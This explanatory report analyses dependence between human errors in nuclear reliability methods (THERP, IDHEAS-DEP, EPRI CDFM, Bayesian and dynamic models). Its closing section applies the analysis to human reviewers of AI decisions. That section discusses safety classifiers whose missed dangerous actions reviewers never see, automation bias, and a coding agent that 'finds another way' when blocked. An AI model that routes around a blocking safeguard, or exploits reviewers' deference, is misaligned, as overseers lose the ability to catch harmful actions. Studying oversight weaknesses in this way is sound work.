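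In principle, researchers could test the fractions by watching many people do two tasks and counting how many of those who fail the first also fail the second. This would take many trials because trained operators seldom fail. If both tasks have a basic HEP of 0.003, researchers would need about 33,000 trials to collect 100 first failures. Among those 100, low dependence would produce about 5 second failures and moderate dependence about 15, which is enough to tell the two levels apart.

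Full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room, supply far fewer trials than that. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes a Korean programme that gathered 165 training records from licensed operators in digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019. The records cover 20 scenarios, with 5 to 12 runs each. If one crew in ten gets an action wrong, a scenario yields about one first failure.

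### Yang and Park's experiment

Researchers can get around the shortage by studying people who make more mistakes. Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) mostly tests briefly trained students on simplified simulators. Park and colleagues say its data should complement data from licensed operators, not replace them.

Yang and Park used SHEEP records of students on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a Korean model of a nuclear plant. They left out the professional operators, who rarely made errors on such a simple machine. The students had to raise the reactor's power from 2% to 50% without triggering a shutdown. From the written procedure, Yang and Park picked 11 actions that someone had got wrong at least once or that could make the whole task fail.

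Their estimator comes from the general THERP formula. Let w be the number of participants who failed the first action and m the number who failed both. The observed conditional HEP is m/w. Setting this equal to a + (1 − a)p and solving for the degree of dependence gives

a = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p)).

Yang and Park use k for p, the basic HEP. If the formula gives a negative number, they set a to zero. They list eight pairs of actions, which the table identifies by their steps in the procedure.

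| Steps | Participants | First action's failure rate | Number who failed both | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, then 8.4 | 15 | 0.25 | 2 | 53% |
| 4.1, then 9.2 | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 33% |
| 4.4.1, then 4.4.2 | 16 | 0.06 | 1 | 100% |
| 5.2, then 6.3.1 | 15 | 0.13 | 1 | 53% |
| 6.3.1, then 6.3.2 | 15 | 0.13 | 2 | 100% |
| 6.3.2, then 8.3 | 15 | 0.13 | 1 | 50% |
| 8.4, then 8.7.1 | 15 | 0.33 | 1 | 20% |
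| 8.4, then 9.2 | 12 | 0.33 | 1 | 25% |

Two of the 15 participants failed step 6.3.2, and one of those two also failed step 8.3, so w is 2 and m is 1. With p at 0.001, a is (1 − 0.002)/(2 × 0.999), or 0.4995. This is almost exactly the value for high dependence, but the estimate is based on only two people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

The two estimates of 53% contain a small error. A failure rate of 0.25 among 15 people would mean 3.75 failures, so the rate must come from 16 people, four of whom failed step 4.1. The 53% comes from dividing a joint rate for 15 people by a first-failure rate for 16. The correct estimate is 50% if all four went on to step 8.4, and 67% if one of them didn't.

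### What such small counts can show

These data include too few first failures to test the values for low and moderate dependence. An estimate near 5% requires about 20 first failures for every double failure, and one near 14% requires about seven. No first action here failed more than five times, so the smallest possible estimate above zero was 20%.

All eight pairs also had at least one double failure, so a pair's estimate must be 100% if only one person failed the first action, and either 50% or 100% if two people did. Four of the eight pairs had only one or two people fail the first action. Yang and Park conclude from the wide spread of estimates that no single level can represent the dependence between human actions. They may well be right, and Swain and Guttmann would have agreed, but estimates from such small counts would vary widely even if the true value were the same for every pair.

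The basic HEP of 0.001, borrowed from SPAR-H, is a bigger problem. The students failed the first actions in 6% to 33% of trials. With a basic HEP this low, the formula attributes nearly all failures on the second action to dependence, including those a struggling student would have made anyway. If the basic HEP for step 8.7.1 were 0.1, the dependence estimate for that pair would drop from 20% to 11%.

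For three of the pairs, a can be estimated without borrowing p, because a is also the gap between the second action's failure rates after a failure and after a success. The second action in each of these pairs is also the first action of another pair, so the table gives its overall failure rate. Subtracting the failures that followed a failure from all its failures leaves those that followed a success. The next table shows the results, assuming that everyone who failed the first action went on to the second.

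| Steps | Second fails after a failure | Second fails after a success | Difference | Yang and Park's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, then 8.4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 11 | 23 points | 53% |
| 5.2, then 6.3.1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 13 | 42 points | 53% |
| 6.3.1, then 6.3.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 13 | 100 points | 100% |

The first pair, steps 4.1 and 8.4, gives little sign of dependence. Five of the 15 participants failed step 8.4, and if failures at the two steps were independent, two or more participants would still fail both about 40% of the time. In the last pair, the same two participants, and nobody else, failed steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2. Given two failures at each step, chance alone would produce that match once in 105 times. The 11 actions form 55 possible pairs, so one such match somewhere is not very surprising, but these two actions are neighbouring parts of one step in the procedure, which is where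 Swain and Guttmann would have looked for strong dependence.

So the experiment gives some support to the guidance on choosing a level, and almost none to the numbers attached to the levels.

### The regression on six factors

Yang and Park also asked which features of a pair go with a high estimate. They recorded whether the two actions were the same or different in six respects and fitted a linear regression, which explained 36.5% of the variation. The regression must have used many more pairs than the eight they list, since the reported p-values are consistent with a sample of about 47. For a pair that matched in all six respects, the predicted value of a was 93.6%.

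| If the two actions differ in | Change in predicted a, percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the display | −26.1 | 0.030 |
| Page of the paper procedure | −5.8 | 0.527 |
| Cognitive activity | +27.9 | 0.042 |
| Type of task | −39.6 | 0.008 |
| Type of component | +9.1 | 0.407 |
| Type of error | −22.1 | 0.036 |

The result for display area agrees with THERP, which already counts closeness in space. Yang and Park take the regression as a sign that factors THERP doesn't traditionally consider may also influence dependence. Surprisingly, a difference in cognitive activity raises the estimate. Yang and Park suggest that gathering information and then acting on it may be one continuous task. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. The six factors don't include closeness in time, which both THERP and SPAR-H treat as important.

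The equation predicts poorly. For two actions that differ only in cognitive activity and component type, it gives a degree of dependence of 131%. For steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, it gives 67.5%, where the direct estimate was 20%. The p-values are probably too low as well, because a regression of this kind normally treats each pair as independent, but the same few participants and actions recur in many pairs.

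Yang and Park call the work preliminary. They list the single scenario, the small number of pairs and the assumed basic HEP among its limitations, and they are adding data.

### Errors on repeated runs of one scenario

Another experiment at Idaho National Laboratory tested for dependence over a longer stretch of work. Twenty-seven participants, mostly without operating experience, used a simplified simulator called Rancor. The researchers had designed the study to compare three kinds of computerised procedure, but the software logged every action, so they could check each action against the procedure. They analysed a loss-of-feedwater scenario, which participants ran up to three times.

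Participants made errors of commission at an average rate of 0.214. An error on the second run was four times as likely after such an error on the first run as after a first run without one. For the third run, the factor was six.

The researchers didn't think they could compare these factors with THERP's levels. We can compare them roughly if we assume that the average rate of 0.214 applied to both of the first two runs. The error rate on the second run is then about 0.52 after an error and 0.13 after none, which makes *a* about 0.39. This is between moderate and high dependence, and happens to be close to the 0.4 from the repeated inspections at the electronics plant.

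Such a factor doesn't show that one error leads to another. Suppose that one participant in four makes the error on 66% of runs, everyone else makes it on 6.5%, and earlier errors have no effect on later ones. The average is again 0.214, and participants who make the error on the first run are again about four times as likely as the others to make it on the second, because most of them are the weaker participants. Differences in skill alone would also give a factor of four on the third run, where the data give six. But not everyone completed three runs, so the higher figure could be chance.

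The same researchers then looked at consecutive steps within a run and found no significant relationship. The correlation between success on one step and an error on the next was −0.126 for errors of commission and −0.054 for errors of omission. They concluded that the outcome of one step doesn't predict the outcome of the next.

This is the most direct negative result on dependence, but it is weaker than it sounds. Restated in terms of failure, the figures show that failure on one step had a correlation of 0.126 with an error of commission on the next and 0.054 with an error of omission. Moderate and low dependence imply correlations of 0.14 and 0.05 when failure rates are equal, so these results are about what THERP would predict for weakly linked steps. They are also compatible with no dependence. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 reliably takes about 3,000 pairs of steps. This analysis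 must have had fewer than 250, because with more pairs the correlation of 0.126 would have been significant at the 5% level.

### Event reports

Reports from working plants avoid the problem of relying on students and simulators. One review for the NRC found 270 human errors in operating events, with more than one in every event. Unnoticed earlier errors outnumbered errors in responding to the events by four to one.

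Plants have backups, so an event usually becomes serious only after several things have gone wrong. A review of serious events will therefore find multiple errors even if the errors are independent, so finding them does not show that the conditional HEP is high. To estimate the conditional HEP, researchers also need cases where someone made the first error and the next person or action corrected it, but those cases seldom lead to an event report.

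Maintenance records are more promising because they include minor faults. Finnish researchers searched about 4,400 failure and repair reports from two plant units for 1992 to 1994 for both single and dependent errors. They analysed 14 dependent errors in depth, partly by interviewing maintenance foremen. Comparing single with repeated errors could give a conditional HEP, but only for jobs in which the same error could have happened again. For example, a mechanic's error in reassembling a pump is relevant only if the mechanic had a second pump to work on.

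### The dispute over whether dependence is real

With so little evidence, some specialists have begun to doubt the concept itself. *Is Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis a Real Phenomenon?* (Mortenson and Boring, 2021) raises the possibility that dependence is only a theoretical idea. Kim and colleagues cite that paper and accept that evidence is scarce, but still consider dependence important to the risk of large systems. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* (Blackman and Boring, 2017) takes the middle position that analysts should apply dependence but shouldn't expect to need it often.

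Part of the trouble is that "dependence" covers two claims. One is that errors occur together more often than they would if they were independent. This is hard to deny, since a shared condition such as fatigue is enough to produce it. Kim and colleagues cite an international simulator study in which crews in difficult scenarios often failed to enter the right procedure. A crew in the wrong procedure is likely to miss more than one action from the right one.

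The other claim is that making an error changes what a person does next. Doubts about this claim are reasonable, since neither Idaho's repeated runs nor Yang and Park's pairs can separate the effect of an error from the kind of person who makes it. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) make the same distinction in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*. In one of their cases, a failure is evidence that a shared procedure is hard to use. In another, the failure itself raises the crew's stress or workload before the next task.

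In *Dependency definitions for quantitative human reliability analysis*, Paglioni and Groth (2022) complain that the field has relied on dependency for nearly 60 years without seriously assessing it. They propose a definition based on causes, under which a dependency may be direct or indirect. Their definition is broader than the one Whaley and colleagues use for event reports because it includes shared causes such as fatigue. The dissertation *Improving the Foundational Knowledge of Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis* applies a causal approach to data from operator crews in a full-scope simulator, and obtains its probabilities from the data instead of from experts. This shows that researchers can estimate dependence from real crews, but a causal model of one scenario does not check THERP's three general-purpose fractions.

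The Idaho researchers have planned experiments in which they induce the first error, once with students and once with licensed operators. If they choose at random who gets the error, weaker participants will be no more likely to get it, so any rise in later errors must come from the error itself. That would be the best test yet of whether one error leads to another, but it would leave out dependence that comes from shared causes. An analyst who put the resulting value of *a* into the THERP formula could therefore underestimate the joint HEP.

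## Methods that replace the five levels

An analyst who assigns high dependence gets a probability for the second failure but no account of what produces it. A plant manager reading the result can't tell whether to change the procedure, the alarms or the crew. Newer methods start from the causes. In the NRC's method, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. In EPRI's, the analyst adds each shared cause to the risk model as an event. Bayesian networks and dynamic models represent how a condition such as fatigue persists from one action to the next.

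### The three steps of IDHEAS-DEP

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's method for assessing dependence between pairs of human failure events. Kichline, Xing and Chang object that older methods judge dependence by what two actions have in common, such as the crew or the room, without explaining how the first failure affects the second. Under IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst recalculates the second action's HEP for the situation the first failure has created, using the same factors as for any single action.

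The first failure can affect the second action in three ways. In consequential dependence, the failure changes the situation, for example by leaving less time. In resource-sharing dependence, both actions need the same staff, tools, water or power, and there isn't enough for both. In cognitive dependence, both actions rely on the same information, procedure or understanding of the plant.

In the first step, a quick check called predetermination, the analyst assigns complete dependence if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and there is no chance to recover from the fault between the actions. Otherwise, the analyst looks for five relationships.

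| Relationship | When it applies | What the first failure might do | Impact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function or system | Same purpose, or same or connected equipment | Give the crew a wrong picture of the plant | 0.002 to 0.3 |
| Time | Actions or their cues close together | Use up time, or hide the second cue | 0.001 to 0.1, or 1 if too little time remains |
| Personnel | Same person or crew | Cause groupthink, fatigue or skipped checks | 0.002 to 0.3 |
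| Location | Same place, or one condition affects both places | Cause heat, noise, smoke or distraction | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Procedure | Same procedure | Make the procedure fit the situation badly | 0.005 to 0.35 |

If none applies, the two actions are independent. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the second step, screening, or skips to the third.

In screening, the analyst takes each relationship that applies and strikes out the effects that wouldn't occur in this case. Groupthink can go, for instance, if someone from outside the crew would have reason to question its decisions. Most of the remaining effects get a low, medium or high impact value, with high as the default when information is missing. The exception is lost time, whose value depends on the ratio of time available to time needed. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the impact values, then

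conditional HEP = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

This is the THERP formula in another form. If a is 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…, the result is a + (1 − a)p. Screening therefore changes only how the analyst arrives at a. Some values coincide. For example, a low cognitive effect from a shared function has an impact of 0.05, the same as low dependence. But a can also be as small as 0.001, and it reaches 0.82 when every effect is at its maximum, excluding cases where the crew has too little time.

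The third step is the detailed analysis. The analyst goes back to IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's method for single actions, and adjusts the inputs that the first failure would have changed. IDHEAS-ECA divides an action into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams, so the analyst can assign the effect to the parts it changes. The first two steps work with HEPs from any method, but this one works only if the analyst can calculate the original HEP with IDHEAS-ECA.

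### A reactor start-up

Kichline and colleagues apply the method to a real event. On 19 August 2020, operators were restarting a pressurised-water reactor under a procedure that limited the rise in power to a factor of ten per minute. The operator at the controls withdrew control rods continuously for 45 seconds, and the power was rising far faster than the limit when the reactor shut down automatically. None of the twelve people in the control room noticed the problem in time.

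The analysis supposes that the automatic shutdown had failed. In the first human failure event, the crew doesn't shut the reactor down by hand when the protection signal appears (HEP 0.093). In the second, the crew doesn't insert the rods when power reaches the level at which the procedure tells them to hold it steady (basic HEP 0.116). That cue comes 10 to 15 seconds after the first. Both HEPs are high because they account for problems investigators found with this crew, such as inexperience, weak supervision, a faulty instrument and the wrong mindset.

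All five relationships apply. Dependence isn't complete, because the procedure probably wouldn't have caused the first failure. In screening, the impact values are 0.05 for function, 0.052 for time, 0.05 for personnel, 0.002 for location and 0 for procedure. The value for function reflects a gap in training, since crews don't practise inserting rods after a failed automatic shutdown. Together, these values give a = 0.146. The next table compares the results with THERP's levels and the SPAR-H table.

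| Basis | Degree of dependence, a | Second fails, given that the first failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 0 | 0.116 | 0.011 |
| IDHEAS-DEP, detailed | about 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| THERP, low | 0.05 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| THERP, moderate | 0.143 | 0.242 | 0.022 |
| IDHEAS-DEP, screening | 0.146 | 0.245 | 0.023 |
| THERP, high | 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.052 |
| SPAR-H table, complete | 1 | 1 | 0.093 |

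Screening gives almost exactly moderate dependence, and the detailed analysis gives slightly less than low dependence. An analyst using the SPAR-H table would get complete dependence and a joint HEP nearly seven times that of the detailed analysis, because the same crew acts in the same room within seconds.

The last defence is to pump in boron, which absorbs neutrons. The basic HEP for this action is 0.0085, and the detailed analysis only raises it to 0.0099 after both earlier failures. Low dependence would give 0.058, about six times as much. Kichline and colleagues reason that a relief valve would open, which is a strong cue, and that the crew would then have about an hour.

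This seems generous to a crew that would already have missed a protection signal and a power reading that the procedure required it to watch. The same analysis mentions groupthink at the plant the following day. The guidance also gives the example of Three Mile Island, where operators didn't add water because they didn't think they needed to. The relief valve may well have alerted this crew, but the low figure depends on that one judgement.

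### Weaknesses of IDHEAS-DEP

The method handles shared causes awkwardly. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count a condition as dependence if it would have existed without the first failure. Inexperience and weak supervision therefore go into both basic HEPs but not into the dependence. That works for the start-up, because investigators already knew the state of the crew. In a plant's basic risk model, nobody knows how good the crew will be, so the analyst uses average HEPs. In the example of the operator who forgets valves when short of sleep, forgetting the first valve doesn't make him any more tired. The analyst would therefore leave out the effect of tiredness and calculate a joint HEP of 1 in 10,000, when the true figure is 3.3 in 10,000.

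The definitions conflict with the warning. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes cognitive dependence as a case where the reason for the first failure probably affects the second action too, which makes that reason a shared cause. An analyst could follow this description and include the operator's tiredness, or follow the warning and leave it out. The 2021 guidance says two actions may still need a minimum joint HEP after the analyst has ruled out every effect, but it doesn't cover how to apply one.

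An analyst can also count one cause several times. For example, a misunderstanding of the plant appears under function, personnel and procedure. Rating it high under all three makes *a* equal to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 0.68, whereas rating it high only once gives 0.3 or 0.35. Kichline and colleagues offer a summary table for finding these repeats, but the analyst has to decide which ones to remove.

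The impact values are judgements too. Each member of the project team proposed values based on IDHEAS-ECA, and the team then discussed them to reach a consensus. The team assumed a fairly simple second action and acknowledges that the values may be too low for a difficult one. An impact value of 0.05 is therefore better explained than THERP's 1/20, but it is not a measurement of how often the second action fails after the first.

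The explanation does make mistakes easier to find. The guidance calculates the chance of running out of time as 0.0016, but then gives it as 0.07 when discussing the uncertainty of the first action's HEP. A reader can check which figure is right from the stated times. On average, the crew needs 1 minute (95th percentile 1.5) and has 3 (95th percentile 4), which gives 0.0016.

The guidance may still change. The NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), a notice published in November, invited public comments on the guidance until 26 January 2026.

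### EPRI's shared-cause events

With IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst still has to find the pairs, and a large plant model contains thousands of combinations. EPRI developed its Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) method largely to avoid that search. In *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (2026), Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues complain that the usual process takes too long, comes too late in building a risk model, and gives conservative results that don't justify the work.

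Under CDFM, the analyst starts with causes and never searches the cut sets for combinations. They first group actions that serve the same safety function, such as keeping the core cooled, and then actions that keep the same support system running, such as the plant's cooling water. For each group, the analyst writes a narrative, a short account of how one cause could make every action in it fail; if none is credible, the grouping is wrong.

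The groups also have to be independent of one another, or the analyst would need a second dependence analysis to connect them. A change of crew, a different goal, a later phase of the response or a success in between all help separate them. If two narratives turn out to share a cause, the analyst may merge the groups.

The analyst represents each group as one event in the fault tree, the diagram of how failures combine to disable a function, and connects this event to every action in the group. An action then fails if either its own failure or the shared event occurs. Engineers already model common-cause failures of pumps and valves this way.

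This removes much of the truncation problem. Suppose an accident needs an initiating event that happens once in 100 years, a pump that fails once in 1,000 demands, and a shared event with a probability of 5 in 10,000. The accident's frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year, far above the usual cutoff, so the software keeps it without special treatment.

### Two ways to quantify the shared event

The first approach is to take the lowest cognitive failure probability in the group. An action's cognitive failure probability is the part of its HEP that comes from failing to notice, understand or decide, rather than from carrying out the action badly. The logic is similar to that of Herberger and Boring's ceiling, since a cause that makes every action fail can't occur more often than the least likely of those failures. The approach is suitable when the probabilities are within about a factor of ten of one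 another, the analyst has worked them out in similar detail, and the lowest one covers the cause in the narrative.

In the second approach, the analyst assesses the shared event as if it were an action, using the same method as for the individual HEPs. The analyst now asks whether one missed alarm, misread instruction or skipped step could defeat the whole group.

If the answer is no for every cause on the list, the analyst adds one that EPRI's usual method for single actions leaves out, that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ if more than an hour is available for recovery and 5 × 10⁻⁴ if less is. They start from 10⁻⁵ in EPRI's older guidance on minimum values and multiply it by five because it is so uncertain. The probability for the shorter period is ten times as high because an emergency team may not arrive soon enough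 to help. Nobody measured either value, and having 61 minutes available for recovery instead of 59 lowers the estimate tenfold.

CDFM also has a floor event, which covers dependence that the groups miss. The analyst connects it to almost every action that operators take after an accident begins. Because it is a single event, the software counts it once, however many cut sets contain it. This avoids the problem Presley and colleagues raised, that a floor on every combination counts the same heart attack repeatedly. But it requires the extreme assumption that whatever the floor event represents makes nearly all the plant's operator actions fail together.

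### The seal-cooling example

The seals on a reactor's coolant pumps need constant cooling and may leak coolant if it stops. Thornsbury and colleagues sorted a plant's operator actions and found seven that help protect the seals.

| Action | Time window (minutes) | Cognitive failure probability | Full HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps, late | 30 | 0.00014 | 0.00057 |
| Start a cooling tower fan | 30 | 0.00044 | 0.00093 |
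| Stop the coolant pumps, early | 16 | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Start the standby cooling-water pump | 13 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Start another charging pump | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Switch the charging pump's water source | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Set up the backup charging path | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

Deciding what belongs in a group takes a lot of judgement. For example, the fan's link to the seals is indirect, and the analysts included it partly because it had no more obvious connection with any other action in the model.

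The cognitive probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 200, so the analysts used the second approach. They found many separate alarms, no shared procedural step and no shared source of misleading information. The only mechanism left was misplaced priorities, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The first approach would give 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Thornsbury and colleagues argue that this lower value might also be acceptable, despite the wide spread, and leave the choice to a later comparison with other events. They mention a fire at the Robinson plant during which the crew overlooked seal cooling, which at least shows that the scenario is credible.

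The shared event can have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, even though the late pump stop's cognitive failure probability is only 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, because the smaller figure left out misplaced priorities. Connecting the shared event to the late pump stop raises that action's overall error rate from 0.00057 to 0.00107, so all seven actions still can't fail together more often than it fails. The first approach, by contrast, counts the 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ twice unless the analyst subtracts it from the action's HEP, which already includes it.

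The contrast with THERP is largest when many actions must fail. Suppose an accident requires all seven failures, in order of their time windows.

| Method | Probability that all seven fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| THERP, low throughout | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| THERP, moderate throughout | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CDFM, lowest cognitive probability | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CDFM, misplaced priorities | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
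| THERP, high throughout | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

CDFM's two results here differ by a factor of less than four, while moving from low to high dependence changes THERP's result by a factor of about 340,000.

CDFM may underestimate the probability that two error-prone actions both fail. With the shared event at 5 × 10⁻⁴, it gives a probability of 0.0017 that any two of the charging actions both fail, compared with 0.0029 under low dependence and 0.018 under high dependence. The value of a is only about 0.014, although the same crew has to complete both actions within ten minutes.

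A slow crew would tend to fail at both, and the shared event doesn't cover that. Thornsbury and colleagues dismiss time pressure as a shared cause because the decisions take a couple of minutes and the average window is 17 minutes. Yet they attribute the high HEPs of the charging actions to those actions' ten-minute windows. An analyst could fix this by giving the three charging actions their own shared event.

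### The peer review of CDFM

In spring 2026, CDFM went through the nuclear industry's formal peer review for new risk-assessment methods. Thornsbury and colleagues, who include the method's developers, report that the reviewers found no fundamental flaws. The reviewers wanted better documentation of the technical basis for identifying the groups, the method's main novelty. They considered CDFM applicable to all operating modes and hazards, but suggested more testing and guidance for hazards such as earthquakes, where analysts often get HEPs by applying multipliers.

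The request for documentation matters because a group the analyst overlooks gets no shared event, and only the floor event then prevents full independence in the model. Slides from EPRI (2026) list the final review report for July 2026 and describe work to resolve the findings as under way. Two utilities are running pilots this year that could show whether different analysts form the same groups.

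### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with probabilities for each effect given its causes. It lets an analyst treat a failure as evidence about a hidden condition.

A simple network can represent the operator who is short of sleep one day in ten. His chance of forgetting a valve is 0.055 on those days and 0.005 on the others, or 0.01 overall. Once he has forgotten one valve, the probability that he is short of sleep rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.055/0.01, or 0.55. His chance of forgetting a second valve is therefore 0.55 × 0.055 + 0.45 × 0.005, or about 0.033. This is the conditional HEP, which the analyst has calculated without choosing a dependence level.

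If he forgets the second valve too, the probability that he is short of sleep rises to 0.93, and his chance of forgetting a third is about 0.052. Dependence grows with each failure, as Samanta and Mitra thought it should, but the chance of forgetting levels off at 0.055, the network's value for an operator who is certain to be short of sleep. To apply the same calculation to a wrong belief, the analyst replaces lack of sleep with a mistaken diagnosis and adds an alarm that makes the mistake less likely to last.

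A network can also include the direct effects of a failure, as Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh's does, so an analyst can separate two things that a THERP level combines.

The probabilities are hard to supply. An action with six possible causes, each present or absent, can need 64 of them, one for each combination. Researchers have estimated some from simulator crews, but few plants have enough data for a whole model, and experts usually have to estimate the rest.

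### Dynamic models

In dynamic models, stress can fade and fatigue can build up over a shift. *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* (Ahn, Heo and colleagues, 2022) applies such a model to a 2002 steam generator leak at the Hanul plant in South Korea. It uses eight performance shaping factors from SPAR-H, two of which, stress and fitness for duty, change over time. Stress from an action builds up, lingers and then disappears. Fatigue follows a curve based on research on shift workers and resets when a new shift arrives.

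Four of the five modelled actions began within the first half hour, and the fifth began about ten hours into the event. Stress from the first four had disappeared by about four and a half hours, so it had no effect on the fifth. Dependence also falls with time under THERP's guidelines, but the analyst has to guess how fast, whereas this model lets the analyst state the rate and defend it.

The rate is still mostly an assumption. The stress curve comes from experiments in biology, and Ahn and colleagues had to take some timings from a simulator study and assume others. They also assumed that every pair of actions was dependent, because they lacked the information to check.

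A more basic limitation is that an action in this model adds to stress whether it succeeds or fails, so the model describes how conditions worsen during an accident more than what a failure reveals about the crew. For example, a crew with the wrong diagnosis could be almost certain to fail again even if it were calm and rested. The effect is also small. By the end of each action, its stress had roughly doubled the HEP, which would raise an HEP of 0.001 to 0.002, while low dependence would raise it to 0.051.

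### Comparison with the five levels

| | Five levels | IDHEAS-DEP | CDFM | Bayesian and dynamic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Little for a pair, but a lot for a full plant model | More for each pair, and the analyst still has to find the pairs | Mostly in forming a modest number of groups | High, since the analyst builds a separate model |
| Data needed | Basic HEPs and a level | Basic HEPs for screening; a full IDHEAS-ECA assessment for the detailed step | Event trees, existing HEPs and their background | Probabilities for every cause and effect, or timings and rates of change |
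| What a colleague can check | The reasons for the level, if the analyst wrote them down | Each effect and its value | The narrative and the membership of the group | Each link, though large models are hard to follow |
| Shared cause | Part of the level | Mostly in both basic HEPs, so average HEPs can hide it | A single event that defeats the whole group | A hidden condition in a network; stress and fatigue in Ahn and colleagues' model |

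The newer methods still rely on judgement, but they apply it to more specific questions. The NRC's impact values come from a team's consensus, and EPRI's probabilities for misplaced priorities come from an adjusted minimum value. Networks often depend on experts, and the stress curve draws on another field. None of the worked examples compares its result with a measured conditional HEP, so the extra detail could make a result look better supported than it is.

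For a single pair of actions, IDHEAS-DEP screening is probably the best replacement for choosing a level directly, because it takes little extra time and shows which effect matters most. CDFM is better for a long chain of actions that one misunderstanding could defeat, where THERP's answer depends heavily on the chosen level. A Bayesian network is worth building when someone can observe the hidden condition or collect enough results to estimate it. Without either, the network may be no more accurate than a well-argued dependence level.

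## Why people who review AI decisions may fail together

The five levels and the newer methods come from nuclear power, but people who review AI decisions often work in a similar chain. An automated safeguard examines an action an AI system proposes, such as deleting a database, and passes or flags it. A first reviewer decides whether the action should go ahead, and a second reviewer checks that decision. If every stage must approve an action, a harmful one gets through only when all of them fail. The second reviewer's value therefore depends on how often they miss harmful actions that the safeguard and the first reviewer have already missed.

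### Review chains in use

The EU's AI Act requires two reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as when software compares a face on camera with a database of known people. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 14(5) makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

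The rule won't apply until 2 December 2027, the date set by the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

Article 14 does not define "separately". Two officers could judge the same photographs without speaking to each other, or the second could open a file that already shows the first one's answer. The probability that both officers err could be very different in these two arrangements.

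Breast screening also relies on double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes three ways of adding AI: as an independent second reader, to determine how many people read the image, or to mark the image while people make all the decisions. When two readers disagree, a panel may settle the disagreement. In the service described in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the panel can see both earlier decisions.

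Software companies use similar chains for AI-written code, though outsiders can't always tell what the rules are. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

In some chains, people see only what the safeguard has stopped. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, used to ask users by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a replacement in which a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky. Safe actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. The user never sees a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly passes, so the user can't catch that error. An analyst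 should therefore check which items reach the reviewers before choosing a dependence level.

### Deference to the automated verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. The second form is more dangerous when a reviewer is supposed to back up a safeguard.

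*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how incorrect advice affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded mammograms alongside a suggested grade from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

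Subtracting one error rate from the other gives a degree of dependence, *a*, of about 0.60 for the inexperienced readers and 0.37 for the very experienced ones. High dependence, at 0.5, lies between these values. The researchers chose which suggestions to falsify, so difficult images are less likely to explain the dependence than they would be if the AI system had made the mistakes itself. But a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, and these figures may not apply to a simple choice between approving and blocking.

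Other experiments have found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. The paper reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include some where the advice was right, so the rate after wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

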